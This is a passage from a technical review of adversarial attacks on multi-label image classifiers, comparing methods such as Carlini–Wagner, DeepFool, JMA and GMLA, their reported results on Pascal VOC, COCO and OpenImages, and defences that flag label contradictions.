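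In the two-label example with a budget of 1, ‖W‖ is √2 and the longest allowed perturbation also has length √2, which gives a limit of 4. Flipping both labels would need 2 × 1.5² = 4.5, so this bound alone proves that they can't both flip.

The theory also links a lower-rank W, in which the labels' scores depend on fewer independent combinations of the inputs, with a lower risk under attack on new data. Yang and colleagues therefore trained some models with a penalty that pushes W toward low rank, applying it only to the last layer in neural networks. The penalty reduced the number of flips much more than adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, and combining the two worked best. However, a strong penalty made the models less accurate on ordinary inputs. The greedy search also gives only a lower bound on C(x), so part of the apparent improvement could come from the search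 performing worse on the penalised models.

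## Prescribing the whole result

Finding the largest possible number of flips is hard because the attacker must choose which labels to flip. An attacker who prescribes the output has already made that choice and only needs to find the smallest perturbation that produces that output. Standard methods solve this problem exactly for a linear model, but for a deep network the attacker has to approximate. Published attacks differ mainly in the approximation they use.

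### One constraint for each label

Song and colleagues state the problem for an attacker who wants to change the labels in A, keep those in B and ignore those in C. Let s_j be +1 if the attacker wants label j present and −1 if the attacker wants it absent. The attack must then

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to s_j · z_j(x + δ) ≥ 0 for every label j in A or B

Each constraint puts one logit on the required side of zero, and a single perturbation δ has to satisfy them all.

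Suppose the input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both starting at 0, and the logits are

person: 2 + x₁ + x₂

bicycle: 2 + x₁

The attacker wants to remove the person and keep the bicycle. The smallest change by L2 length is (−1, −1), with a length of 1.41. It lowers the person logit to 0, so any further step in that direction removes the label. It leaves the bicycle logit at 1, so keeping the bicycle does not require a longer change. If the bicycle logit started at 0.5, however, x₁ could not go below −0.5, and the smallest change would be (−0.5, −1.5), with a length of 1.58.

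Adding a label to A or B can only rule out perturbations, so the smallest perturbation that works either stays the same size or grows. It can grow a lot when labels depend on the same pixels, because the gradients that hold some labels fixed may then oppose the attack, as Mahmood and Elhamifar found. A solution usually exists if the perturbation budget is large enough. A 448-by-448 colour image has 602,112 pixel values, and if those values can change without limit, a linear model can always satisfy 20 constraints with independent gradients.

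Chen and colleagues still used this formulation in 2026, with C empty. Because their attacker sees only the final labels, their search rates any candidate as infinitely bad if one label differs from the prescribed result. Attackers who can see scores and gradients have a better option because they can measure partial progress.

### Turning the constraints into a penalty

The multi-label Carlini–Wagner attack replaces each constraint with a hinge, which is zero when the label is on the required side and otherwise grows with the distance to the threshold:

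minimise ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ_j max(0, −s_j · z_j(x + δ))

The attacker can minimise this by gradient descent, in which every label still on the wrong side pushes with equal weight.

The factor λ determines how heavily the objective weights a violated constraint relative to the size of the perturbation. In the first version of the example, moving a distance d along the person label's gradient lowers its logit by 1.41d, so the move lowers the objective only if λ is above 0.71. With a smaller λ, it is best to leave the input unchanged. Song and colleagues therefore search for λ, starting at 100,000 and running ten rounds of up to 1,000 gradient steps each. They halve λ after a success and multiply it by ten after a failure. They keep the perturbation that satisfies the most constraints and break ties by size.

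The hinge falls to zero at the threshold, so the attack stops pushing a label once it gets there. Song and colleagues found that the final probabilities clustered around 0.5. Such results are fragile, and saving the altered images as JPEGs moved many of the predictions back toward their original values. Tondi and colleagues describe a version in which each term is max(0, γ − s_j · z_j), so a positive γ makes the attack push every label some way past its threshold.

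Equal weights can also be a poor choice when the attack can't satisfy every constraint. Su, Wu and Zhu give an example in *Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting*, using a photograph of a person, a motorbike and a boat that the attacker wants to hide. With equal weights, the attack by Song and colleagues lowered their probabilities to 0.62, 0.55 and 0.38, which hid only the boat. Cutting the weight on the person to a tenth gave 0.87, 0.39 and 0.37, which hid both the motorbike and the boat. This helps an attacker who values partial success. If the attacker needs exactly the prescribed output, both attempts failed, and the second left the person further from the threshold.

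### Solving a linear version

The multi-label DeepFool attack replaces each score with its tangent at the current image, which makes every constraint linear in δ. Let the columns of a matrix P be the gradients of the scores in A and B, and let q list the change that would bring each score to its threshold. The attack takes the step

δ = P(PᵀP)⁻¹q

then recomputes the gradients and repeats, up to 20 times in the experiments. The matrix in front of q is a pseudo-inverse, which gives the shortest δ that changes every score by exactly the amount in q.

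The original constraints are inequalities, but the pseudo-inverse treats them as equalities. A label that the attacker wants to keep may already be far on the right side of the threshold, and the pseudo-inverse still moves it to the threshold. In the example, the step is (−2, 0), which brings both logits to 0. This step is 41% longer than necessary, and it leaves the bicycle label where a small further change could remove it. With two labels to change and 18 to keep, most of the step may go into moving labels that should stay where they are.

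A second weakness comes from applying the method to sigmoid probabilities. The sigmoid curve is nearly flat for confident predictions. At a probability of 0.99, the logit must fall by 4.6 to bring the probability to 0.5, but extrapolating along the tangent gives a fall of about 49. A step based on that estimate is more than ten times too long. This may explain much of the attack's large distortion. Tondi and colleagues also warn that working with final scores makes the attack prone to vanishing gradients.

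Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming*, keep the inequalities and limit the largest change to any pixel value. They linearise the loss instead of the scores. Liu and colleagues restate the method in general terms, and with binary cross-entropy it becomes

minimise u subject to −u ≤ δ_i ≤ u for every pixel value i, and ∇ℓ_j · δ ≤ log 2 − ℓ_j for every label j

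Here ℓ_j is the loss on label j, measured against the attacker's desired output, and log 2 is its value at the threshold. The auxiliary variable u turns the L∞ norm into linear inequalities, which a linear-programming solver can handle.

Liu and colleagues write the constraint with a single symbol for the loss, but the constraint has to apply to each label separately. Suppose a model classifies all 20 labels correctly with 99% confidence, and the attacker wants to flip two. The unaltered image's total loss against the desired output is about 9.4. The total for 20 labels at their thresholds is 13.9, so the unaltered image would already satisfy a constraint on the total.

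The log loss suits labels that must flip better than labels that must stay. For a label at 0.99 that should disappear, the tangent gives a required logit drop of 4.0, close to the true value of 4.6. For a label at 0.99 that must stay, the tangent gives a safe logit drop of 68, but the true limit is still 4.6. The program therefore does little to protect these labels until they come close to their thresholds.

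Zhou and colleagues report much smaller distortions than earlier attacks, with competitive success rates. But according to Tondi and colleagues, those tests changed only one label per image.

### Ranking instead of thresholds

Some models only rank labels, without a fixed threshold for deciding which are present. For these, Song and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a required order: labels the attacker wants absent at the bottom, ignored labels in the middle and labels the attacker wants present at the top. When there are no ignored labels, their first ranking attack, Rank I, minimises

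‖δ‖ + λ · max(0, max exp(f_a) − min exp(f_b))

where f is a label's probability, a runs over the unwanted labels and b over the wanted ones. The penalty compares only the highest unwanted label with the lowest wanted one, and it disappears once those two are in the right order.

Song and colleagues point out a case in which this attack does nothing. A model gives three labels probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.99. The second and third are true, and the attacker wants to remove the second. Both unwanted labels, the first and second, already rank below the third, so the penalty is zero. The attack therefore leaves the input unchanged, and a thresholded model still reports the second label.

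Their second attack, Rank II, adds two requirements. Labels the attacker removes must rank below the labels that were absent all along, and labels the attacker adds must rank above the true labels that stay. In the example, the second label must now fall from 0.98 to below the first label's 0.01, which would normally put it far below any threshold.

### The 2018 experiments

Song and colleagues first presented their attacks in 2018 and tested six methods on an Inception v3 image classifier retrained for Pascal VOC. The two one-step methods were the fast gradient sign method and a variant that divides the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking its sign. Each of the main tests used 1,000 photographs and required the attack either to flip one positive and one negative label or to reverse all 20 labels.

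The table gives the share of required flips each method missed. The last column gives the share of label pairs still in the wrong order after the attempt to reverse all labels on VOC 2012.

| Method | Two labels, VOC 2007 | Two labels, VOC 2012 | All 20, VOC 2007 | All 20, VOC 2012 | Wrongly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 90% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Fast gradient, L2 | 91% | 89% | 94% | 95% | 94% |
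| Carlini–Wagner | 5% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 1% |
| DeepFool | 71% | 88% | 92% | 91% | 86% |
| Rank I | 19% | 20% | 85% | 90% | 1% |
| Rank II | 0% | 1% | 88% | 90% | 1% |

The one-step methods failed in every test, but not because their changes to the image were too small. In the two-label test on VOC 2012, their root-mean-square change was about 5.9 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 2.4 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. A gradient taken once, at the original image, apparently predicts poorly how several scores will change when the image changes that much.

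How the Carlini–Wagner and ranking attacks compare on VOC 2012 depends on the measure. Rank II missed 90% of the flips but put 99% of the pairs in the right order, with changes less than half as large as Carlini–Wagner's. It probably did this mainly by removing the original labels. VOC 2012 photographs have few positive labels, so an attack that removed them all and added none would miss about 93% of the flips. It would still get the order right if the former positives ended up below the other labels, even with every probability close to zero.

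Rank II also reached 0.9996 on mean average precision, another measure of ranking. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly every label counts as wanted in this test. The fast gradient sign method scored 0.85 even with 94% of the pairs in the wrong order.

Rank II's additional constraints cannot explain why it did slightly worse than Rank I in this test, although Song and colleagues attribute the difference to them. The constraints compare labels the attacker changes with labels the attacker keeps, and here all 20 must change, so none are kept.

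The 5% figure for the Carlini–Wagner attack is also less reliable than it looks. On VOC 2007, the same attack missed 55% of the flips, even though the changes were similar in size and the network had the same architecture and almost the same accuracy. Song and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They then tested the three best methods on removing "person" and adding "sheep", with 100 VOC 2007 photographs for each task.

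| Method | "Person" not removed | Change, in brightness levels | "Sheep" not added | Change, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 7% | 1.6 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Rank I | 98% | 0.1 | 83% | 3.0 |
| Rank II | 0% | 5.2 | 15% | 3.5 |

Rank I's result on "person" repeats the 0.98 and 0.99 case on real photographs. Every image had at least one other positive label, so the attack only had to lower the score for "person" slightly below that label's score. Rank II removed "person" every time but needed a change more than three times as large as the Carlini–Wagner attack's.

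Rank II did worse at adding "sheep" because ranking a label first doesn't guarantee it a high score. The attack can also put "sheep" first by lowering the other labels' scores, whereas removing "person" requires pushing its score below others that are already close to zero. When adding "sheep", Rank II also changed 1.8% of the decisions it was supposed to keep, or about one label for every three photographs.

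### Measuring distance by its cost in pixels

A single-label attack can concentrate on one or two outputs, because raising the target class's logit lowers the other classes' probabilities. Tondi and colleagues argue that this is close to the best strategy for one-hot labels but inefficient otherwise. In the multi-label case, many logits must each end up on a prescribed side of a threshold, and a change that moves one usually moves others. Correcting them one at a time can therefore undo earlier corrections. The multi-label Carlini–Wagner attack handles all the logits together, but it doesn't account for how they move together or which movements require only a small perturbation.

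Their alternative is JMA, the Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack, which Tondi and colleagues published in its journal version in 2025. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of the gradients of all the logits, one row per label. Under a linear approximation, a perturbation δ moves the logits by d = Jδ. The shortest perturbation that produces a given movement d is Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d, and its squared length is

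‖δ‖² = dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

The square root of this quantity is a Mahalanobis distance, which weights directions unequally. Here it measures how much the pixels must change to produce a given movement of the logits.

In the example with both logits at 2, letting the bicycle logit fall slightly takes a smaller perturbation than holding it fixed. The nearest acceptable point in ordinary distance has a person logit of 0 and an unchanged bicycle logit. It is 2 units away, and reaching it requires the perturbation (0, −2), which also has length 2. The point with a person logit of 0 and a bicycle logit of 1 is 2.24 units away, but reaching it requires only the perturbation (−1, −1), which has length 1.41.

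JMA finds the cheapest acceptable point. The resulting perturbation is a weighted sum of the labels' gradients,

δ = Σ_j λ_j · s_j · g_j, with every λ_j ≥ 0

where g_j is the gradient of label j's logit. In the example, the weights are 1 for person and 0 for bicycle. If the bicycle logit starts at 0.5, the weights are 1.5 and 1, so the attack pushes harder on the person and props up the bicycle. A label with room to spare gets no weight. DeepFool's pseudo-inverse has no such restriction on the weights. Its step of (−2, 0) consists entirely of a push against the bicycle, the label that the attacker wanted to keep.

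Finding the weights is a non-negative least squares problem, for which fast solvers exist. The general version of JMA compares the target output with every other possible output, which would mean 1,048,575 constraints for 20 labels. Since any combination of labels is allowed, one constraint per label is enough, which reduces the total to 20.

If the model were linear, one step would be enough. Real networks aren't, so JMA tries the full step and checks the output. If the output matches the target, a binary search between the original and altered images looks for a smaller change that still works. If it doesn't, the attack takes a short step in the same direction, recomputes the Jacobian and tries again.

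### How many labels JMA could change

Tondi and colleagues tested JMA on 200 images at a time and counted an attack as successful only if the whole output matched the target. The table gives the success rate at each method's best setting.

| Model and collection | Labels to flip | JMA | Carlini–Wagner | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, VOC 2012 | 2.1 of 20 on average | 100% | 100% | 58% |
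| Inception v3, VOC 2012 | 5 of 20 | 95% | 90% | 0% |
| Inception v3, VOC 2012 | 10 of 20 | 88% | 72% | 0% |
| Inception v3, VOC 2012 | 20 of 20 | 26% | 0% | not reported |
| Swin-B, COCO | 10 of 80 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIP-based, COCO | 10 of 80 | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| CLIP-based, NUS-WIDE | 10 of 81 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first row used label combinations found in the training data, and the others used random label flips, some of which produced absurd combinations. In one case, JMA made the model miss the car in a photograph and predict a person, a cat, a cow, a dog, a sheep, a bicycle, a chair, a potted plant and a monitor.

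In the easiest test, JMA's advantage was speed. It took about seven seconds per image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took almost eight minutes, and with its largest step size JMA usually succeeded on the first step. The five-point difference with five flips could be due to chance, but the gaps with ten flips are too large for that. JMA also flipped ten labels every time on three other models trained on VOC 2012, including a ResNet-50 on which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 59% of the time.

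A test on single-label traffic signs supports the claim that concentrating on one or two outputs suits one-hot labels. At a success rate of about 81%, JMA's mean squared change was twice that of the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, although JMA was far faster.

Tondi and colleagues also report the average share of labels "successfully modified", but their numbers fit a different measure, the share of all labels that match the target. By that measure, an attack that does nothing scores 50% when the attacker wants to flip 10 of 20 labels, and 87.5% when the attacker wants to flip 10 of 80. The linear-programming attack's 52% in the first case is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing. On COCO with Swin-B, the Carlini–Wagner attack scored 76% to 80%, which is probably worse than leaving the images alone. When all 20 labels must flip, the two measures agree, and JMA's 68% means it flipped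 an average of 13.6 labels.

The Carlini–Wagner attack scored below 9% in that last test, whereas Song and colleagues had flipped 95% of the labels with it on the same collection and architecture. The two teams trained their networks with different losses and started the search for λ at very different values, 100,000 in the earlier work and at most 0.5 in the later. Either difference could matter, so the weak results may reflect the settings as much as the method.

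Tondi and colleagues conclude that JMA can change up to half the labels even as the number of labels grows, and that no earlier attack could do this. But on the two larger collections, they tried to flip only ten labels, about an eighth of the total. They also left out PGD and its relatives because these would need a new loss for multi-label models. Multi-label versions of these attacks exist, and the momentum attack that Liu and colleagues tested made one model report all 20 labels for every VOC photograph, adding about 18 false labels to each. In van Thiel's experiments, a similar attack flipped nearly all 80 COCO labels within a budget of about 8/255. JMA's successful 20-label attacks changed the images by about the same amount, a root-mean-square of 8.5 brightness levels. The models differ, so these results can't be used to rank the attacks, but they show that flipping more than half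 the labels was already possible.

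## Changing some labels without disturbing the rest

JMA gives each label its own constraint, so it requires a separate gradient for every label. This is manageable with 80 labels but slow with thousands, so an attacker who wants to hide a car from a model with 9,600 labels needs a faster way to keep the other labels unchanged. Keeping all of them unchanged may also be a mistake, because an output that includes "vehicle" but no kind of vehicle looks suspicious.

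### Exclusive, correlated and linked by meaning

Multi-label classifiers don't assume that labels exclude one another, but the labels can still depend on each other. Any two labels allow four answers: both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Exclusivity rules out "both", but the meanings of the labels can rule out a different answer. For example, every car is a vehicle, so "car" without "vehicle" is impossible, while the other three answers are possible.

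Correlation between labels makes some combinations more common without ruling out the others. Suppose 1,000 photographs include 500 with a person and 100 with a bicycle. If the labels were independent, about 50 photographs would show both. If 80 do, the labels are correlated, but the other 20 bicycle photographs are still ordinary pictures without a person, such as a bicycle leaning against a wall.

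Classifiers learn correlations from their training data. A network that has mostly seen bicycles with riders may treat a rider as evidence of a bicycle, so a change that lowers the bicycle score may lower the person score too. Some attackers exploit this. *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) targets the label most strongly correlated with the one under attack, to keep the perturbation small. One version of van Thiel's CLASS likewise favours labels whose scores move together. Unlike these correlations, links in meaning between labels hold without exception, but separate sigmoid outputs don't force a model's predictions to be consistent with them.

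### Opposing gradients

In 2024, Mahmood and Elhamifar began with the simplest attack, which raises the binary cross-entropy on the chosen labels and ignores the others. When they used it to hide a bicycle in one photograph, the "person" label also changed once the budget passed 0.125, although they wanted to keep it. The labels "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" stayed in the output until the budget reached 0.2, although the classifier no longer recognised any particular vehicle.

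An obvious remedy is to subtract a second loss that covers all the other labels:

maximise Σ ℓ_j over the chosen labels − Σ ℓ_j over the other labels

Here ℓ_j is the loss on label j. The first sum pushes the chosen labels to flip, and the second keeps the other labels from changing. If the labels share features, however, the two sums push the pixels in opposite directions. With thousands of labels, the second sum can also be much larger than the first.

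On OpenImages, a collection with 9,600 labels, Mahmood and Elhamifar measured the conflict between changing some labels and preserving the rest. In most cases, the cosine of the angle between the two pushes was −0.8 or lower, where −1 means exactly opposite. They suspect the model had learned spurious correlations between labels.

The attack itself may cause part of this opposition. Unless it reaches its budget first, an attack on the combined loss stalls where the two gradients cancel, which means their cosine is −1. Every attack method starts with the same gradients at the unaltered image, but the measurements differ between methods, so some of them must come from partway through an attack.

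### Projecting the attack

A two-pixel example shows how the second loss can defeat the attack. Suppose the chosen label's loss has gradient g = (4, 3) and the total loss on the other labels has gradient h = (6, 8). A small step δ changes these losses by about g · δ and h · δ. The gradients are nearly parallel, so a step along g also sharply raises the loss on the other labels. The combined objective has gradient g − h = (−2, −5), and a small step in that direction lowers both losses, which keeps the other labels in place but makes the chosen one harder to flip.

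Mahmood and Elhamifar instead require the other labels' total loss to stay the same. To first order, this means h · δ = 0, so they remove the part of the attack that lies along h:

p = g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) h

In the example, g · h is 48 and ‖h‖² is 100, so p = (4, 3) − 0.48 × (6, 8) = (1.12, −0.84). The table compares steps of length 1 in each direction, using the linear approximation.

| Direction | Unit step | Change in chosen label's loss | Change in other labels' loss |
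|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen label only, g | (0.80, 0.60) | +5.0 | +9.6 |
| Combined objective, g − h | (−0.37, −0.93) | −4.3 | −9.7 |
| Projected, p | (0.80, −0.60) | +1.4 | 0 |

Only the projected step attacks the chosen label without disturbing the others, but it raises that label's loss much more slowly than a step along g does. If g and h were exactly parallel, the projected step would be zero.

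The constraint applies only to the total loss, so one label's loss can rise if another's falls by the same amount. JMA avoids this by using separate constraints. But the projection needs only two gradients per step, regardless of the number of labels. Labels near the threshold also contribute most to h relative to their own gradients, so the constraint gives more weight to the labels most likely to flip by accident.

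For an L∞ budget, Mahmood and Elhamifar take the sign of g, project it, and rescale the result so that the largest pixel change equals ε. In the example, the sign is (1, 1), the projection is (0.16, −0.12) and the rescaled step is (ε, −0.75ε). This method only approximates the solution of the linearised problem, though they present it as the solution. With g = (10, 1) and h = (2, 1), it gives the step (−0.5ε, ε), which lowers the chosen label's loss by 4ε, while the opposite step would raise it by the same amount. Such reversals are probably rare with hundreds of thousands of pixels.

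The full method has a second rule, which Mahmood and Elhamifar describe as a fallback for the infrequent cases where the gradients are aligned. It scales the two gradients to equal length before combining them, so that the large group of other labels can't dominate. In their OpenImages tests, they used this rule whenever the cosine was above −0.85. The fallback therefore also handled gradients that clearly opposed each other, and the projection handled only the most severe conflicts.

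### Labels that must change together

For the classifier's output to make sense, some labels the attacker did not choose must also change. Mahmood and Elhamifar call the full set, including the chosen labels, the consistent target set. They find it by searching a label hierarchy from each chosen label down to its descendants and up to its ancestors.

Suppose "vehicle" has the child "wheeled vehicle", which has the children "bicycle" and "motor vehicle". "Motor vehicle" in turn has the children "car" and "motorbike". The labels that must disappear depend on what else the model has recognised:

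| Kinds of vehicle recognised | Label to hide | Labels that must disappear |
|---|---|---|
| car | car | car, motor vehicle, wheeled vehicle, vehicle |
| car, motorbike | car | car |
| car, bicycle | car | car, motor vehicle |
| car, bicycle | vehicle | all five labels present |

In the second row, the motorbike still justifies all the broader labels. In the third, the bicycle justifies "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" but not "motor vehicle". The search covers only removing labels. An attacker adding a false "car" label would also have to add the broader labels.

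Mahmood and Elhamifar built hierarchies for Pascal VOC and NUS-WIDE from WordNet, a database of English words and their relationships. Adding broader categories to the original labels brought the totals to 35 for Pascal VOC and 116 for NUS-WIDE. For OpenImages they used the official hierarchy, which covers only 600 of the 9,600 labels.

### How much each part helps

They named the complete attack GMLA and tested it on ML-GCN, ASL and the attention-based ML-Decoder. The table gives the results for ASL with one target label and a budget of 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels. An answer counts as consistent only if the target flipped and the whole output fits the hierarchy. The "unrelated" columns give, for successful attacks, the share of labels outside the consistent target set that changed.

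| Attack | VOC: flipped | VOC: consistent | VOC: unrelated | NUS-WIDE: flipped | NUS-WIDE: consistent | NUS-WIDE: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target loss only | 100% | 52.8% | 4.6% | 100% | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| Target loss and holding loss | 100% | 39.7% | 2.3% | 100% | 35.5% | 0.7% |
| Linear programming | 15.8% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 20.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| GMLA | 100% | 98.8% | 2.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 0.8% |

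The hierarchy explains nearly all of GMLA's advantage. The attack with the holding loss also flipped every target and disturbed about as many unrelated labels as GMLA did, but the resulting predictions were often inconsistent because it kept "vehicle" in place while removing "car". Ignoring the other labels produced consistent predictions more often than holding them, since attacking "car" tends to lower the correlated "vehicle" score too. Opposing gradients hindered the attack more against ML-Decoder on NUS-WIDE, where the holding loss reduced the success rate to 73.6%, compared with 95.1% for GMLA.

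The projection helped on OpenImages, where Mahmood and Elhamifar compared three attacks on the ASL model with a larger budget of 0.05. All three used the consistent target set but treated the other labels differently. Each cell gives the share of images in which all the chosen labels flipped, followed by the share of unrelated labels that changed.

| Chosen labels | Others ignored | Holding loss | GMLA |
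|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%; 0.53% | 91.4%; 0.30% | 100%; 0.32% |
| 2 | 99.0%; 0.65% | 52.7%; 0.21% | 99.0%; 0.16% |
| 3 | 100%; 0.77% | 22.5%; 0.05% | 99.0%; 0.21% |
| 5 | 98.1%; 0.88% | 10.1%; 0.02% | 96.5%; 0.06% |

With five chosen labels, the holding loss made the attack fail nine times out of ten. An attack that ignored the other labels had a high success rate but changed about 84 unrelated labels per image, while GMLA changed about six. The two successful attacks each scored 82% for producing consistent answers. With two chosen labels, GMLA also did better on consistency, scoring 93.8% compared with 77.9%.

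### Contradictions as evidence of an attack

A defender can look for the same contradictions that GMLA avoids. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, an earlier paper by Mahmood and Elhamifar from 2022, tested a check that flags any parent label in the output that has no child present. The attacks tried to remove one label and were limited to changes of about one brightness level.

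On Pascal VOC, the check caught 72% of successful attacks on ML-GCN when the attacker ignored the other labels, and 95% when the attacker held them all fixed. For ASL, the figures were 37% and 92%. Holding the other labels fixed made attacks easier to catch because it left the removed label's parents without support. An attacker who changed the consistent target set and held everything else fixed escaped detection every time, on all three models and both collections.

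These detection rates cover only attacked images, so they don't measure how many ordinary photographs the check would flag. False alarms are likely. If the list of labels has no "tractor", the correct labels for a photograph of a tractor include "vehicle" but none of its children. "Car" without "vehicle" is always a mistake, but the paper's two written conditions don't cover this case. One requires a present parent to have a present child, and the other requires a parent to be absent when all its children are absent, which is the same rule.

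Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, use rules of both kinds. They write each rule in formal logic and turn it into a penalty. For "every car is a vehicle", the penalty would be

p_car · (1 − p_vehicle)

If the model gives "car" a probability of 0.9 and "vehicle" 0.1, the penalty is 0.81, but if it gives both 0.9, the penalty is 0.09. The detector sums the weighted penalties for all the rules and rejects the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Melacci and colleagues set the threshold to reject about 10% of unaltered validation images. They also add the penalties to the training loss, so that the model learns to satisfy the rules on normal images.

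They tested this on a collection of animal photographs, with labels for seven animals and for properties such as "flies" and "lays eggs", and on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes belong to 20 broader groups. One attacker worked on a substitute model and didn't know the rules. The other had full access to the real model and added the penalties to the attack's objective. The table gives the accuracy on the animals or the hundred classes for a model trained with the rules. Rejecting an image counts as correct if an attacker has altered it and as an error otherwise.

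| Images | Without rejection | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, unaltered | 99.1% | 93.2% |
| Animals, attacker without the rules | 76.7% | 98.3% |
| Animals, attacker with the rules | 31.7% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-100, unaltered | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100, attacker without the rules | 51.6% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-100, attacker with the rules | 31.4% | 37.6% |

The check clearly helps on the animal photographs, but partly because one of the rules requires exactly one of the seven animals to be present. Melacci and colleagues gave this rule ten times the weight of the ordinary rules. There is no comparable rule for a photograph of a street.

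The third dataset, PASCAL-Part, is closer to an ordinary multi-label problem because one photograph can show several objects and their parts. Its rules link objects to parts. For example, a motorbike must have a visible wheel, headlight, handlebar or saddle. Rejection also helped on this dataset, but it helped models trained without the rules more. Small parts are hard to recognise, so the model's predictions often break the rules even on unaltered images.

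### When the check fails

An attacker who knows the rules can satisfy them. In one example from Melacci and colleagues, the attack first changes a bird's label from albatross to ostrich, and the penalty rises sharply because the bird's other labels no longer fit. The attack then keeps adjusting the image until the penalty falls below the threshold and the detector accepts it. This requires a larger perturbation. It is hard to tell from the table how much knowing the rules helps, because the attacker who knew them also had direct access to the model.

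Some attackers succeed without knowing the rules. Melacci and colleagues ran a version of AutoPGD that raises the ordinary cross-entropy on the animals and ignores the penalties. Against a model that had the detector but was trained without the rules, it reduced accuracy to 36.8%, slightly below the 39.3% left by the attack that used the rules. It probably pushed the images so far into another class that the related labels changed too. If a model's labels are correlated strongly enough, the wrong labels will be consistent with each other. Melacci and colleagues saw the same problem on CIFAR-100, where successful attacks often activated both a false class and the broader group it belongs to.

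A rule of the form "if car, then vehicle" also can't detect a missing "car" label, because it applies only when the model predicts "car". An attack that removes every label satisfies all such rules. Melacci and colleagues therefore require at least one label to be present, but this would wrongly flag a photograph of an empty road.

Many harmful changes break no rule relating the labels. In Mahmood and Elhamifar's hierarchy for Pascal VOC, "person" and "dog" both fall under "organism". If an attacker removes the "person" label from the photograph of a person, a bicycle and a dog, "organism" is still correct because of the dog, so the remaining labels are consistent. Label correlations give the defender little help, since dogs and bicycles often appear without people. A detector that rejected unusual label combinations would also reject unaltered photographs of unusual scenes.

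Mistakes in the rules seem to matter less. When Melacci and colleagues altered four of the animal rules or added four false ones, the model became less accurate, but rejection still gave a significant improvement against an attacker who didn't know the rules. Rejection also helped after they removed every rule about mammals and birds.

### One pattern for many images

GMLA computes a new perturbation for each image, whereas the universal perturbations that Mahmood and Elhamifar studied in 2025 are meant to work on any image that contains the chosen labels. Perturbations trained separately for each label failed when added together, partly because of how they were trained.

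The training raises the loss on the pattern's own label and penalises a change in any other label's decision. The penalty for another label is

max(0, −tanh(z · z′))

where z and z′ are that label's logits before and after the attack. This is zero as long as the logit keeps its sign, so a pattern that makes another label more confident incurs no penalty.

Suppose "person" and "car" both have a logit of 2. The person pattern lowers the person logit by 3 and raises the car logit by 2, and the car pattern does the reverse. Each pattern alone removes its own label, but together they leave both logits at 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, so neither label disappears. More than doubling both patterns would remove both labels, but it could exceed the budget.

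To prevent this, Mahmood and Elhamifar train all the patterns together. For each label, they add its pattern to a random selection of the others, each scaled by a random weight between 0 and 1. They then adjust the pattern so that the mixture still flips that label but doesn't change labels whose patterns are not included. They also assume that the patterns are orthogonal. To attack a new combination of labels, the attacker adds the relevant patterns and clips the sum to the budget.

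For 100 labels, this takes 100 patterns instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Mahmood and Elhamifar tested 100 OpenImages labels on the ASL model with a perturbation budget of 0.05. For comparison, they trained dedicated patterns for a sample of combinations. The table shows the share of images in which all the chosen labels flipped.

| Method | 1 label | 2 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
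| Dedicated pattern for each combination | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| Sum of separately trained patterns | 97.6% | 29.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Separately trained patterns, fitted weights | 97.6% | 49.4% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Patterns trained together | 97.3% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.2% |

Fitting the best weights for each combination worked better than a plain sum but still failed with ten labels, so the problem lies mainly in the patterns, not in how the attacker mixes them. Mahmood and Elhamifar confirmed this by testing many mixtures of two patterns. They found a sizeable region of mixtures where both labels disappeared only when the two patterns had been trained together.

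They also tried training each pattern against the most damaging mixture they could find instead of a random one. This did much worse, with a success rate of only 32.3% for 20 labels.

The combined patterns are less precise than the attacks on individual images. With one chosen label on COCO, they changed 8.9% of the ASL model's other decisions, compared with 6.5% for a dedicated pattern. Penalising such changes more heavily weakens the attack. On NUS-WIDE, raising the penalty's weight from 15 to 30 cut the share of other decisions changed from 8.3% to 6.6%, but also cut the success rate from 98.5% to 85.5%. Mahmood and Elhamifar again attribute this trade-off to correlated labels, because it is hard to change one label while keeping those correlated with it unchanged.

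How often the patterns work on another model depends heavily on the pair of models. On NUS-WIDE, patterns trained on ASL to change five labels at once succeeded on ML-Decoder 75.4% of the time. Patterns trained on ML-Decoder never succeeded on ASL.

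## Attacks on the top k labels

GMLA and most of the other attacks described so far push logits across a fixed threshold. Systems that annotate images or categorise documents from a long list of labels often have no threshold and always return the k labels with the highest scores. To remove "person" from this output, an attacker has to move another label into the top k in its place. The labels therefore compete for places, although a photograph can show a person, a bicycle and a bus at once.

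### Limited places

A model that always returns three of 20 labels has only 1,140 possible outputs, compared with 1,048,576 for a thresholded model. Because the number of returned labels is fixed, any label an attacker removes is replaced by another. If an attacker removes every true label from the top three, the model returns three false ones, whereas a thresholded model could return no labels.

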